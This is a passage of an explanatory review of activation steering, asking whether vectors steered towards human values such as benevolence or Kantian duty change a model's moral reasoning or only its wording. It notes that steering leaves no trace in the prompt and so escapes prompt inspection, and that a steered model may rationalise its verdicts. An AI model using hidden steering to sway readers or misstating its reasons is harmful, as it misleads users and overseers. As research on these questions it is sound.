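# Whether Value-Steered Language Model Text Reflects the Intended Value

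## How a value is steered and what faithful output would mean

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. To steer the model, a researcher adds another list of numbers, the steering vector, to those activations. The prompt and the model's weights, which were set during training, don't change.

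Researchers first used steering vectors for fairly simple properties of text, such as mood and topic. They now also build them for human values such as benevolence, respect for tradition and Kantian duty, but they disagree about what kind of change results. A model steered towards Kantian duty might judge a case by Kant's standard, judge it as before but use the word "duty" more often, or write more earnestly about morality in general. A reader who sees only one paragraph of output could easily confuse these outcomes.

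The difference matters in practice. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, cite evidence that a model's moral advice shifts readers' judgments, and they point out that steering leaves no trace in the prompt. Someone checking the prompt for an attempt at influence would therefore not detect the steering.

### Building the vector and adding it

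Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token's activations through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the activations passed between layers the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. At any point in the stack, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's original encoding and everything the earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

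Steering depends on this addition. When a researcher adds a vector at a middle layer, the later layers receive it through the same channel as any other layer's output and process it along with everything else.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, obtained such a vector from two words. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the residual stream at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" recording from the "Love" recording. When they added the difference back, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of the insult it had produced before. They multiplied the difference by an "injection coefficient" to set the strength of the steering.

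One pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, since any two prompts differ in accidental ways too. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. (Many later papers cite this work under Panickssery's earlier surname, Rimsky.) They were after behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, and they started from multiple-choice questions where one option shows the behaviour and the other its opposite. The model processes each question twice, once ending in the letter of the first option and once in the letter of the second. The steering vector v is the average difference between the activations at those letters:

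v = (1/N) Σ [ a(question, positive answer) − a(question, negative answer) ]

N is the number of questions and a( ) stands for the activations at one chosen layer. Later, while the model writes, the researchers replace its state h at that layer, at every position after the prompt, with

h + αv

The multiplier α is the strength of the steering, and a negative α pushes the opposite way.

For example, suppose the residual stream held three numbers instead of the hundreds or thousands in real models. If the activations average (2, 1, 0) for the positive answers and (1, 1, 2) for the negative answers, then v is the difference, (1, 0, −2). At α = 2, steering adds 2v, so a state of (0, 3, 1) becomes (2, 3, −3). The middle number stays the same because its average was equal for both sets of answers.

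This cancellation makes the method attractive because it removes from v whatever the two sides of the contrast share. But v keeps all their differences, including unintended ones. Panickssery and colleagues could keep their contrast tight because their paired prompts differ by a single letter. Prompts that contrast values can rarely be matched so closely.

For *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) collected about 26,000 questions covering twenty values, each with one answer that expresses the value and one meant to be neutral about it. For each value they sampled 200 questions, built the steering vector from most of them and kept the rest for testing. Almost all the questions come from a collection of human-written arguments. People wrote the value-expressing answers, while a language model wrote the neutral ones, for example by disputing the cost of a proposal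 or pointing to side effects. So the two answers differ in the value, in who wrote them and, it seems, in whether they support the proposal. To test whether the difference in who wrote them mattered, Abootorabi and colleagues had a model paraphrase the questions and both sets of answers, then rebuilt the vectors. Their main comparison between steering methods held up. They also checked 100 of the generated answers by hand and judged 89 valid. In the failures, usually the neutral answer still expressed the value or the two answers hardly contrasted.

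To build a steering vector, Xu and Sun gave a model the same moral dilemma with two different requests. One asked only for a decision and its reasons, and the other asked for these under a named and defined ethical framework. The vector is the average difference in the activations at the last token of the prompt. The second request differs from the first both in asking for a framework at all and in asking for a particular one, so vectors for rival frameworks can have similar effects.

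The theory doesn't specify which layer to steer, so researchers search for it. Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer on 50 held-out questions per behaviour and found that layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in a 7-billion-parameter model. Abootorabi and colleagues picked the layer where the activations for the two kinds of answer were furthest apart, which was layer 15 in their main model. Xu and Sun used layer 20 of 32 for their main experiment.

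Strength is harder to choose, because too much steering damages the text. Panickssery and colleagues saw quality fall at large multipliers and kept to a narrow range. Abootorabi and colleagues found that a steered model picked the value-expressing answer out of two options more often as α increased, until α reached 15 to 20, and less often after that. These figures shouldn't be compared between papers, because the model receives the product αv, so the effect of a given α depends on the length of v. Xu and Sun first scale v to length one, and their highest setting, α = 3, adds only a sixth to a half of the average difference's original length. With an unscaled vector, α = 1 adds the full length.

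Even with a well-chosen setting, steering works unevenly. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reviews results in which a steering vector has the intended effect on average but no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts.

### Two families of values

The experiments draw mainly on two sources for their values, one from psychology and one from moral philosophy.

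*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) treats values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide the life of a person or group. Schwartz's original theory, published in 1992, has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle, with values that have similar motives next to each other and values whose pursuit tends to conflict on opposite sides. The researchers treat the circle as continuous, so it can be divided more or less finely. In 2012 they divided it into nineteen values and tested the result on 6,059 people in ten countries. The data supported treating the nineteen as distinct and largely supported their predicted order around the circle.

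Benevolence, for instance, concerns the welfare of the people one deals with often. Its neighbour, universalism, extends that concern to everyone and to nature. Power and achievement lie opposite these two values. *Understanding values*, an online explainer from i2Insights, calls the first pair self-transcendence and the second self-enhancement.

Abootorabi and colleagues use a version of the circle with twenty values spaced 18 degrees apart, and they take the expected similarity of two values k steps apart to be the cosine of 18k degrees. Caring for one's own group and concern for justice to all people are one step apart, so their expected similarity is 0.95. Values five steps apart have an expected similarity of zero. Caring for one's own group and dominance over others are ten steps apart, so their expected similarity is −1. The order of the values comes from Schwartz's theory, while the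 equal spacing is a modelling choice.

A text applies a Schwartz value only if it uses the value's goal as its reason. An answer steered towards benevolence should recommend an action because it protects someone close to the person deciding. This is hard to check because neighbouring values can support the same advice. Advice to look after an ailing parent fits benevolence and universalism equally well, and the two can be distinguished only in a case where helping the parent would be unfair to a stranger.

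The second family consists of theories about what makes an act right. Xu and Sun use two of these: Kantian deontology, in which the rightness of an act depends on the rule it follows, and act utilitarianism, in which it depends on the welfare the act produces. They observe that a Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend, but for different reasons. The Kantian refuses because deception treats a person merely as a means, and the utilitarian because the lie would reduce welfare overall. The Kantian and the utilitarian reach different verdicts when a lie would save a life.

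Ethical theories suit an experiment better than Schwartz's values in one respect. Most people hold all of Schwartz's values to some degree and weigh them against each other, whereas each ethical theory is meant to settle a case by its own standard. A researcher can therefore score the same answer on both the theory the vector was built for and a competing theory, and see which one the answer relies on. One-line definitions leave out much of Kant and of utilitarianism, and Xu and Sun acknowledge that their scoring does not cover every philosophical interpretation.

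### An invented case with four answers

The following case and its answers are invented. Your friend is hiding from a man who has threatened to kill her. He is about to phone you and ask where she is. She begs you to tell him that she has left the country. Should you?

Suppose a researcher has steered a model towards Kantian duty, with act utilitarianism as the competing value. Philosophers disagree about whether Kant's standard must forbid even this lie; this example uses the strict reading, which forbids it. The model could give any of four answers.

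- Answer A: "Kant teaches us to put duty first. Here one false sentence costs almost nothing and your friend keeps her life, so lying does far more good than harm. Tell him she has left."
- Answer B: "A lie only works because people generally take each other at their word, so you could not want everyone to lie whenever they had a good enough aim. It would also manage this man through a belief he never agreed to. Don't tell him she has left. You owe him no answer at all, though, so refuse to talk and call the police."
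- Answer C: "This is a hard moral choice. Honesty matters, and so do compassion, loyalty and the safety of the people we love. With care and integrity, I think you should tell him she has left."
- Answer D: "Nobody could want a world in which everyone lies whenever they have a good enough aim, and deceiving this man treats him as a mere tool. That makes the lie wrong, whatever it would achieve. So tell him she has left."

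Answer A names Kant but then weighs consequences. If steering had only added Kant's name to a calculation the model would have made anyway, it would have had a surface effect, changing the words but not the standard. Answer B applies a Kantian standard without mentioning Kant. Answer C would be a category effect, a shift towards moral talk in general rather than the value the vector was named after. Answer D gives Kantian reasons but reaches a verdict that contradicts them.

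### Four things "faithful" can mean

Someone who calls a steered answer faithful to Kantian duty may mean that the text applies the Kantian standard to the case, that the conclusion follows from the reasons in the text, that those reasons actually produced the conclusion, or that the same standard would govern the model's answers to other cases. People easily switch between these meanings, and an answer can satisfy any one of them and fail the rest.

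Value faithfulness means applying the standard. Answer B does this and Answer A doesn't, but a search for the word "Kant" would misclassify both, so the answers have to be read. Xu and Sun scored 3,792 answers from each of their three models on the main set of test cases. Researchers usually hand this work to an LLM judge, a second language model that scores the text against written criteria. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how much of the target behaviour an answer displayed, on a scale from 1 to 10. Xu and Sun had their judge score each answer on three narrower criteria for each framework, with 0, 1 or 2 points for each criterion: the standard the answer uses, how it applies that standard to the situation, and how well the standard supports the conclusion. The framework's score is the total divided by six. In their checks, an answer that only named a framework earned no points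 for application.

Whether an answer's conclusion follows from its premises is a separate question from whether it applies the intended value. Answer A reasons well enough from its own premises. If the lie does far more good than harm, and if good and harm are what count, then one should lie. But this is the wrong value. In Answer C, the stated considerations would support refusing to lie just as readily as they support lying. Answer D invokes the Kantian standard but reasons badly from it, so a judge that looked only for signs of that standard would probably accept it. Xu and Sun guard against this to some extent, since their judge gave an inverted Kantian argument no points for application or for support of the conclusion.

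A careful reader can judge everything discussed so far from the text alone, but not reasoning faithfulness, which is whether the stated reasons produced the conclusion. Two models could both write Answer B, word for word. In the first, the thought about everyone lying leads to the refusal. In the second, the steering vector makes a refusal likely before any argument appears, and the model then composes an argument to fit. This second case is rationalisation, and a steered model may well do it. The two texts are identical, so no judge could give them different scores. Xu and Sun state that their scores measure the reasoning expressed in a response, not the model's internal reasoning.

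A chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, does not ensure that the stated reasons produce the verdict. The model takes in its own earlier words as it goes on, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the usual procedure adds αv at every position that the model generates, including the positions where it writes the answer, so the vector can change the verdict either through the written reasons or directly. To find out which happens, a researcher has to alter the reasons and see whether the verdict changes. The sample responses that Xu and Sun print all give the decision first and the explanation second, so the written explanation cannot have caused the written decision and can at best accurately report something that happened inside the model beforehand.

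Reasoning can be faithful without reflecting the intended value or being logically sound. The model behind Answer A may have reached its verdict by weighing the good against the harm, in which case its stated reasons are faithful but not Kantian. In Answer D, what the model wrote about wrongness and tools may have made the words "tell him" more likely through an association that isn't logically valid. That reasoning would still be faithful, because it helped cause the conclusion, even though it doesn't support it.

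The remaining sense is whether the value also guides the model in other cases. For Schwartz this is part of what a value is, since he defines values as goals that hold across situations. Suppose the model behind Answer B reached its verdict by exactly the reasoning it wrote down. Someone then asks it whether to break a promise to one person in order to benefit five, and it adds up the benefits. Its first answer was faithful in every sense that concerns a single answer, yet Kantian duty does not govern what the model does. The reverse can also happen. A model might refuse to endorse any lie, in case after case, and accompany each refusal with the vague talk of Answer C. Its decisions would follow a Kantian rule, but its text would never apply that rule, and its stated reasons would neither support the decisions nor play any part in producing them.

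That kind of consistency needs direct testing because steering vectors often lose their effect in contexts unlike those from which researchers extracted them. Braun lists this as a known limit of the method and notes that a change in the prompt can be enough to cause it.

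## The case that steering reaches the value itself

A steering vector for benevolence might carry the meaning of benevolence, or only something that accompanied it in the examples, such as a turn of phrase or a preference for one kind of answer. Either vector could make a model's text look more benevolent, so studying benevolence alone won't distinguish them, but studying other values as well might. Schwartz's theory places benevolence next to universalism and opposite power and achievement, and there is no reason to expect an accidental feature of the examples to follow that arrangement.

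If steering reaches the value itself, the vectors for different values should relate to each other as the values do in the theory's circle, and steering a model towards one value should strengthen its neighbours and weaken its opposites. If both predictions held, it would be hard to dismiss the vectors as accidents of wording, because researchers build each vector from examples of one value and never give the model the circle.

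### Comparing the vectors with Schwartz's circle

Abootorabi and colleagues tested both predictions on their twenty values. For each pair of values, they compared the expected similarity with the cosine of the angle between the two steering vectors. Expected similarity runs from 0.95 for neighbours on the circle to −1 for opposites. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

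The average of all twenty vectors was subtracted from each one before the angles were measured, because a large part common to every vector can hide the differences between values. Suppose, as an invented example, that the benevolence vector is (5, 1), the dominance vector is (5, −1) and the average of all twenty is (5, 0). The first two look almost identical, with a cosine of 24/26, or 0.92. After the subtraction they are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their cosine is −1. But the comparison then can't show how large the common part is, and anyone who steers a model with the original vector adds that part too.

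Abootorabi and colleagues ranked the 190 possible pairs of the twenty values by the similarity the theory predicts and again by the measured similarity of their vectors, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings are identical, and 0 would mean they are unrelated.

They repeated this for seven steering methods. Four of these build vectors from differences between the model's activations, or internal states, on value-expressing and neutral answers. The simplest uses the mean difference, as Panickssery and colleagues did. The sparse-feature method takes the difference after a sparse autoencoder, a second network, has rewritten the activations as a long list of features with only a few active at once. A rotation method turns the activation vector towards the mean-difference direction without changing its length, and a path method moves the activations in small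 steps towards the region where value-expressing answers lie.

The remaining three methods optimise the vector for its effect on the model's behaviour. Two of them train the vector until the model favours the value-expressing answer over the neutral one, and the third estimates how a single training update would have shifted the activations. Optimisation can select any direction that produces the wanted answer, whether or not the model represents the value along it.

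The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. The gains and the paraphrase and single-value checks are for the base model, which was not trained to follow instructions. The gain is the percentage-point increase in how often the model chose the value-expressing answer out of two when steered.

| Method | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Paraphrased examples | Single-value examples preferred | Gain |
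|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 10.0 |
| Mean difference | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 11.7 |
| Rotation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 9.4 |
| Path | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 9.7 |
| Optimised on preferences | 0.12 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.01 | 8.9 |
| Optimised on answer probability | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.07 | 9.6 |
| One-update estimate | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 5.5 |
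| Unsteered activations | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.12 | – |

The unsteered activations already follow the circle a little. Vectors built from activation differences follow it more closely, while vectors optimised on behaviour hardly follow it. The same split appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.50 for the activation-difference vectors and −0.05 to 0.11 for the behaviour-optimised vectors.

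The gains on Qwen3.5-9B differ much less. Optimising on answer probability made the model choose the value-expressing answer 9.6 points more often, almost as large a gain as the sparse-feature method's, though the vector has no clear relation to the theory. So an increase in value-expressing answers doesn't by itself show that the vector represents the value.

Larger models matched the theory better. With the mean-difference method, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter one. But instruction tuning lowered the correlation for every method. The chatbots that people ask for advice are instruction-tuned, so few of their users encounter the kind of model that produced the figure of 0.51.

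Paraphrasing the examples left the mean-difference correlation at 0.46, so the contrast between human and machine prose doesn't explain the correlation. But paraphrasing can't change which answers support a proposal and which dispute it. Because that difference affects all twenty values, subtracting the average vector should remove most of it from the correlations. The difference could still inflate the gains, since the test questions also pair a supporting answer with a disputing one.

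### How much a correlation of 0.51 shows

A correlation of 0.51 is only partial agreement. Abootorabi and colleagues also computed the correlation between the expected and measured similarities without ranking them, and again got 0.51. Its square is 0.26, so the theory accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the measured similarities. They reasonably note that human questionnaire data also reproduce the circle only approximately, so nobody should expect a perfect match. But they give no human score on the same measure, so it's hard to tell whether 0.51 is close to the practical limit.

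Abootorabi and colleagues report a p-value of 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the 0.51, which would all but rule out chance if the 190 observations were independent, as their standard test assumes. The observations aren't independent, because they are pairs drawn from only 20 vectors. Each vector enters 19 pairs, so a single misplaced vector changes 19 similarities. A better test, which the paper does not report, would shuffle the value names among the vectors thousands of times and count how often the shuffled names match the circle as well as the real ones do.

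A repeat of the analysis with 200 fresh questions per value gave a sparse-feature correlation of 0.45. This shows that the arrangement of the vectors is stable, but not how easily a stable arrangement of twenty vectors could resemble the circle by chance. The result would probably still pass a shuffling test, though the odds against chance would be much less extreme.

A more serious possibility is that the circle comes from the examples themselves. Annotators labelled each human-written argument with every value they found in it. The 25,517 items from this source come from at most 9,324 arguments, so each argument serves as an example of nearly three values on average. If people who appeal to the welfare of their own group often appeal to justice as well, the vectors for those two values will be built from similar texts and point in similar directions, regardless of how the model represents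 the values.

To check this, Abootorabi and colleagues rebuilt the vectors from a sample that used single-value arguments wherever possible. The sparse-feature correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31. The correlation for the unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, and they attribute part of the drop to the change of sample. Vectors built from differences still did clearly better than optimised ones. But about half of the new sample still carried several labels, so nobody knows how much of the correlation would remain if every argument had only one.

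If overlapping labels forced the vectors into a circle, we might expect the optimised vectors to form one too, because they came from the same examples. They don't, which is some evidence against that explanation. It isn't decisive, since optimisation can settle on any of many directions that work and so lose a similarity that was present in the texts.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) provide separate support in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, using Schwartz's original ten values and a different kind of contrast. They had a model answer 26,334 questions that people had put to chatbots, then used GPT-4o-mini to sort the answers into those that expressed a given value and those that didn't. The steering vector is the difference between the average activations of the two sets. Because one model wrote both sets, the vector can't reflect a difference between human and machine authors.

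Han and colleagues built two versions of each value's vector. The intrinsic version comes from answers the model gave without any instruction about values. The prompted version comes from answers it gave under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told it to prioritise the value. For each value, they then extracted the main direction the two versions share.

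In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ten common directions fell into clusters that matched Schwartz's broader groups of values, and a two-dimensional map of them captured 72.5% of their variation. After Han and colleagues rotated and scaled this map to fit the theoretical circle, the fit for the four broad groups had an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. For the ten separate values, the fit was significantly better than random baselines, a kind of comparison that the study of twenty values lacks. The directions along which the two versions differ did not form a circle. Here too, an answer can express more than one value, so overlapping labels may again explain part of the fit.

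The circle is good evidence that the vector carries the meaning of the value's name, but even a perfect circle would not show that the model applies the value. A model trained on a great deal of text will have learned that kindness is closer to fairness than to domination. A vector that only made the vocabulary of kindness more likely could therefore also lie near the vector for fairness and far from the one for domination. To apply a value, a model has to use its meaning to decide something, so the evidence from behaviour matters more.

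### What steering one value does to the others

To test the prediction about neighbours and opposites, Abootorabi and colleagues steered a model towards each value in turn and scored it on test questions for all twenty, which gives a 20 × 20 grid of changes. For example, one cell shows how much more or less often the model picks the universalist answer when steered towards benevolence. Excluding the 20 cells where the steered and tested values are the same leaves 380 changes.

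Some vectors raise almost every score, and some values rise under almost any vector. Abootorabi and colleagues removed both tendencies by subtracting the row and column averages. Suppose, hypothetically, that steering towards benevolence raises universalism by 8 points, dominance by 4 and the other values by 6 on average. Subtracting the row average leaves universalism at +2 and dominance at −2, so the corrected grid shows dominance going down even though the model picks dominant answers more often than before. Their finding that steering suppresses opposing values therefore means that those values scored lower than the averages would predict, not necessarily that they fell.

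With this correction, vectors built from differences behaved much as the theory predicts. Abootorabi and colleagues averaged the effects at each distance around the circle of values and scored how consistently the averages fell as distance grew, where 1 means they fell at every step. On Qwen3.5-9B, the four difference-based methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83, and the three optimised methods scored between 0.08 and 0.20. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference-based methods scored between 0.43 and 0.99. The optimised methods had negative scores, meaning their effects tended to be larger on more distant values.

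This is stronger evidence than the angles between vectors because it concerns what the model chooses, but it still has several weaknesses. The model chose between two ready-made answers, so it never had to reason in its own words. On the split that Abootorabi and colleagues describe, each value has only about 20 test questions, so a single changed choice moves a cell by about five points. The labels also overlap. If a test argument for universalism also expresses benevolence, a benevolence vector should help with it for that reason alone.

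The two groups of methods also differed in strength on Llama-3.1-8B. Three of the four difference-based methods raised the target value by 17.6 to 19.9 points, compared with 6.0 to 7.5 points for the optimised ones, and stronger steering may simply produce a clearer pattern. Abootorabi and colleagues pooled the fourteen combinations of method and model to see what best predicted the spread of effects to other values. Agreement with the circle correlated at 0.84 with one measure of that spread, compared with 0.78 for the gain on the target value. On a measure that ignores the size of the effects, agreement with the circle had a larger lead of 0.18. With fourteen data points, these figures can't cleanly distinguish a vector that carries the right meaning from one that is just effective.

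Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the side effects of steering in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* and got a result less favourable to the theory. They put questions such as "Should I hang around doing nothing?" to two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT. The model played one of 125 invented characters, wrote a short thought and then answered yes or no. The questions covered 17 values from a collection of psychological questionnaires. To steer the model, they multiplied one sparse feature by 100 at the position of the words "your values" in the prompt.

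Kang and colleagues recorded how value scores changed together across 2,525 combinations of character and feature, and used a causal-discovery algorithm to draw a graph of which values influence which. For comparison, they had GPT-4o draw a graph guided by Schwartz's theory. Then they steered the models with new characters and questions and counted how often other values changed.

In Llama3-8B-IT, the values that should change according to the model's own graph did so 74% of the time, while the others changed 46% of the time. With the graph based on Schwartz, the rates were 49% and 55%. In Gemma-2B-IT, the rates were 57% and 51% with the model's own graph, and 43% and 53% with the one based on Schwartz. In both models, the side effects that the human theory predicted were less common than those it did not.

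That is evidence against the claim that steered values move together as human values do. It doesn't refute the circle, because the 17 values include some, such as anxiety disorder and social cynicism, that have no place on it. GPT-4o also produced the graph from its own interpretation of the theory, and the count records changes in a value without their direction, which is what the circle mainly predicts.

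### Whether the change holds across questions and languages

If steering changes a value, it should push the answers to different questions about that value in the same direction. Kang and colleagues found that it mostly did, though about one change in five went the wrong way. Random changes would go the wrong way half the time, so the steered features do tend to push answers in one direction, but someone who held a value firmly would be more consistent.

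In the achievement example, the model answers in one condition that it should carry on until everything is perfect and should not hang around doing nothing, which is described as boring and unproductive. Both answers flip in the other condition, where the reasons given are that perfection leads to disappointment and that doing nothing helps to clear the head. One answer goes from yes to no and the other from no to yes, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the change.

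Kang and colleagues also classified each written thought and the answer that followed it separately as yes, no or unsure. The two disagreed in 18% of Gemma's responses before steering and 20% after, and in 15% of Llama's both before and after. Steering therefore changed answers, but they still matched the thoughts about as often. This helps the case that steering reaches the value, because a crude disturbance would probably have caused more disagreement, though it doesn't show whether the thought produced the answer. The researchers also altered the activations only at two words of the prompt, so they weren't pushing particular words into the text as the model wrote it.

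Han and colleagues used a wider range of tests. One was Schwartz's questionnaire, which asks respondents to rate on a six-point scale how well a description fits them. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, intrinsic vectors raised the English score for the target value by 1.86 points on average, and prompted vectors raised it by 2.44. When the model responded to the items in its own words and GPT-4o scored the responses from 0 to 10, intrinsic vectors raised the score by 1.03 points and prompted vectors by 1.12. These rises are roughly a tenth of the scale, compared with over a third on the six-point version, so steering moved the free text far less than it moved the ratings.

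Han and colleagues tried the same vectors, built in English contexts, on translations of the questionnaire into Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. Over all five languages, scores on the six-point scale rose by an average of 1.74 points with intrinsic vectors and 2.21 with prompted ones. The intrinsic vectors did worst in Korean, where the rise was still 1.29. Han and colleagues conclude that the vectors capture meaning that does not depend on a language. The result rules out a vector that holds only English words, but not one that holds words from several languages, because the part of the prompted vectors that the intrinsic ones lack also promoted translations of the value's name.

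Intrinsic vectors seem less prone than prompted vectors to make the model repeat the value's name. When Han and colleagues steered the model towards achievement in written responses to dilemmas, the frequent words were "work", "project" and "high" under the intrinsic vector, and "achievement", "growth" and "goals" under the prompted one. Writing about someone's project without using the word "achievement" goes beyond repeating a label, but a word count can't show whether the model's advice rests on the value.

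To find out what each version adds, Han and colleagues removed from one vector whatever lies along the other. For the intrinsic vector v and the prompted vector p, the remainder is

v − (v·p / p·p) p

where v·p is the sum of the products of matching entries. If v = (3, 1) and p = (2, 0), then v·p = 6 and p·p = 4, so the calculation subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 0) and leaves (0, 1).

On the six-point questionnaire, averaged over the five languages, the remainder of the intrinsic vectors raised scores by only 0.47 points, while the remainder of the prompted vectors raised them by 1.62. Most of the intrinsic vectors' effect on the questionnaire therefore comes from what they share with the prompted vectors. This is encouraging, because the shared directions reproduced Schwartz's circle. Han and colleagues trace part of the prompted vectors' additional effect to a direction that recurs across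 all ten values and makes the model more compliant with instructions, so a prompted vector's high questionnaire score overstates how much of the value it carries. In the free responses, the prompted remainder's advantage almost disappeared, with a gain of 0.52 points compared with 0.48 for the intrinsic remainder.

### From abstract descriptions to concrete choices

A vector that represents an idea should work on cases quite unlike the texts it came from. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this by learning vectors from general discussion of a value and applying them to specific situations. They tested six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on ten values they chose themselves, including patriotism, equality, integrity, curiosity, courage and rest.

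For each value, Zhang and colleagues prepared 800 short passages that explain a sentence, half about the value and half about something else. GPT-4o rated every word from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. They then trained a probe, a weighted sum of the activations at one layer, to predict these ratings, and used the probe's weights as the steering direction.

Researchers steered six language models towards or away from a value while asking them whether abstract passages and short stories related to that value, and which of two actions to choose in everyday dilemmas. In the stories and dilemmas, steering towards the value made all six models more likely to see it in the text or choose the action that fits it, and steering away had the opposite effect. Judgements of the abstract passages barely changed.

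Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors inside the model while their application remains adjustable. A plainer explanation, which they partly give themselves, is that the unsteered model was already close to certain on most of the abstract passages, whereas they had discarded stories and dilemmas on which it was that certain. Steering strong enough to raise a probability from 50% to 70% raises one of 99% to only about 99.6%. This also limits the positive result, which shows that steering can change decisions on which a model was uncertain but leaves open what it does to those on which the model was nearly certain.

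Some of the sample outputs support this position. In one dilemma, you have promised to help a friend prepare for a job interview, and your manager asks you to stay for a client meeting that could lead to promotion. Unsteered, Llama3-8B stays for the meeting. Steered away from integrity, it also stays and cites the career opportunity. Steered towards integrity, it goes to help the friend and gives a reason based on integrity, that a promise is a commitment one should keep.

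Other samples are much weaker because the model has only matched a word in the story. One story describes a scientist who held on to an unpopular theory out of ego and "not by courage". When Qwen3-8B is steered towards courage, its output links the story to courage on the grounds that the text contrasts courage with ego. Another story describes a failing power grid as a system under stress and not at rest, and the steered model's output links it to the human value of rest because the text mentions rest.

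The probe may have learned the value's name along with the idea, because Zhang and colleagues required the name in every sentence they asked GPT-4o to write about a value. The two-option test format also adds some doubt. The dilemma template puts the action that fits the value first, so a vector that merely favoured option A would produce a similar shift.

Han and colleagues had the model write its own responses to dilemmas in which two values conflict, and GPT-4o-mini compared each steered response with an unsteered one. Both versions of the steering vectors made the target value more prominent, and the prompted version had a slightly larger effect. A response could be rated higher because it used the value to decide the dilemma or just because it talked about the value more.

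The study also tested the steered model on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark built from text games that records how often a player seeks power or acts unethically. Steering towards power raised both scores, and steering towards benevolence lowered both. This result is harder to explain by vocabulary than the study's other results, because the scores depend on the actions the model selects. However, power and benevolence are opposites, so a general push away from or towards decent behaviour would move the scores the same way.

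## The case that steering changes wording and tone

An answer that appeals to benevolence is likely to sound different from one that doesn't. It may be warmer or longer, or praise and blame people more freely. A steering vector averaged from such answers will carry these differences along with the value, so a steered model might imitate the way benevolent people write while judging the case as it did before. On this view, readers mistake the new tone for a new moral standard.

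### What a mean difference picks up

Averaging over many pairs of examples cancels random differences between them but not systematic ones. Suppose 70% of the answers expressing a value hedge their claims, compared with 30% of the neutral answers. If hedging adds the same vector d to the activations wherever it occurs, the steering vector will contain (0.7 − 0.3)d = 0.4d on top of whatever the value contributes. Collecting ten times as many answers would only make the estimate of 0.4 more precise.

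The contrasting prompts researchers use often differ in more than the property they are meant to isolate, so steering can change wording and tone instead. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), one pair meant to isolate formality asks first for a professional email about quarterly performance and then for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. The two prompts also differ in medium and reader, and probably in length. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as common differences between the two sides of a contrast.

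*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) deliberately introduced topic bias into steering vectors. It built vectors for ten concepts from a steering benchmark, once with a natural mix of topics and once with about 90% of the examples from a single topic group. With the skewed examples, the steering score of one averaging method fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Its vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 72% of the vector's squared length lay along that direction. Removing that part raised the score to 0.583, which means the skewed vector still contained the concept.

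That repair relied on knowing which direction to remove. The researchers' own method needs no topic labels and reached 0.543, but it would probably struggle with a tone that nearly always accompanies a value, because few examples would show one without the other.

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) studied a vector built from the difference between unsafe and safe answers. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between matched activations to split the vector into components. Some components of this "unsafe" vector were related to refusal, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way, so the vector contained separable parts. The researchers also expected some components to capture only style, tone or noise, and included a step to filter these out.

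A contrast can also pick up a preference for one answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this for a task with the labels "entailment" and "contradiction". If a model's mistakes fall mostly under one label, steering along the difference between its successes and failures pushes it towards a label, overriding its answer without improving its judgement. Value contrasts run a similar risk when value-expressing answers tend to support a proposal and neutral ones dispute it, as they seem to in the data that Abootorabi and colleagues used. Their paraphrase check could not remove that difference.

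### How steered text differs from unsteered text

In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the changes in the text directly. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT on eleven behaviours, using 8,284 questions that each have two opposing answers. Several behaviours are close to values: endorsing average utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise average well-being), being conscientious, seeking wealth and condoning physical force. Others concern AI, such as accepting modification towards worse goals.

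Many of these questions offer only "Yes" and "No", so the two sides of the contrast hardly differ in style. If that were enough to keep style constant, steering should have changed little besides the answer.

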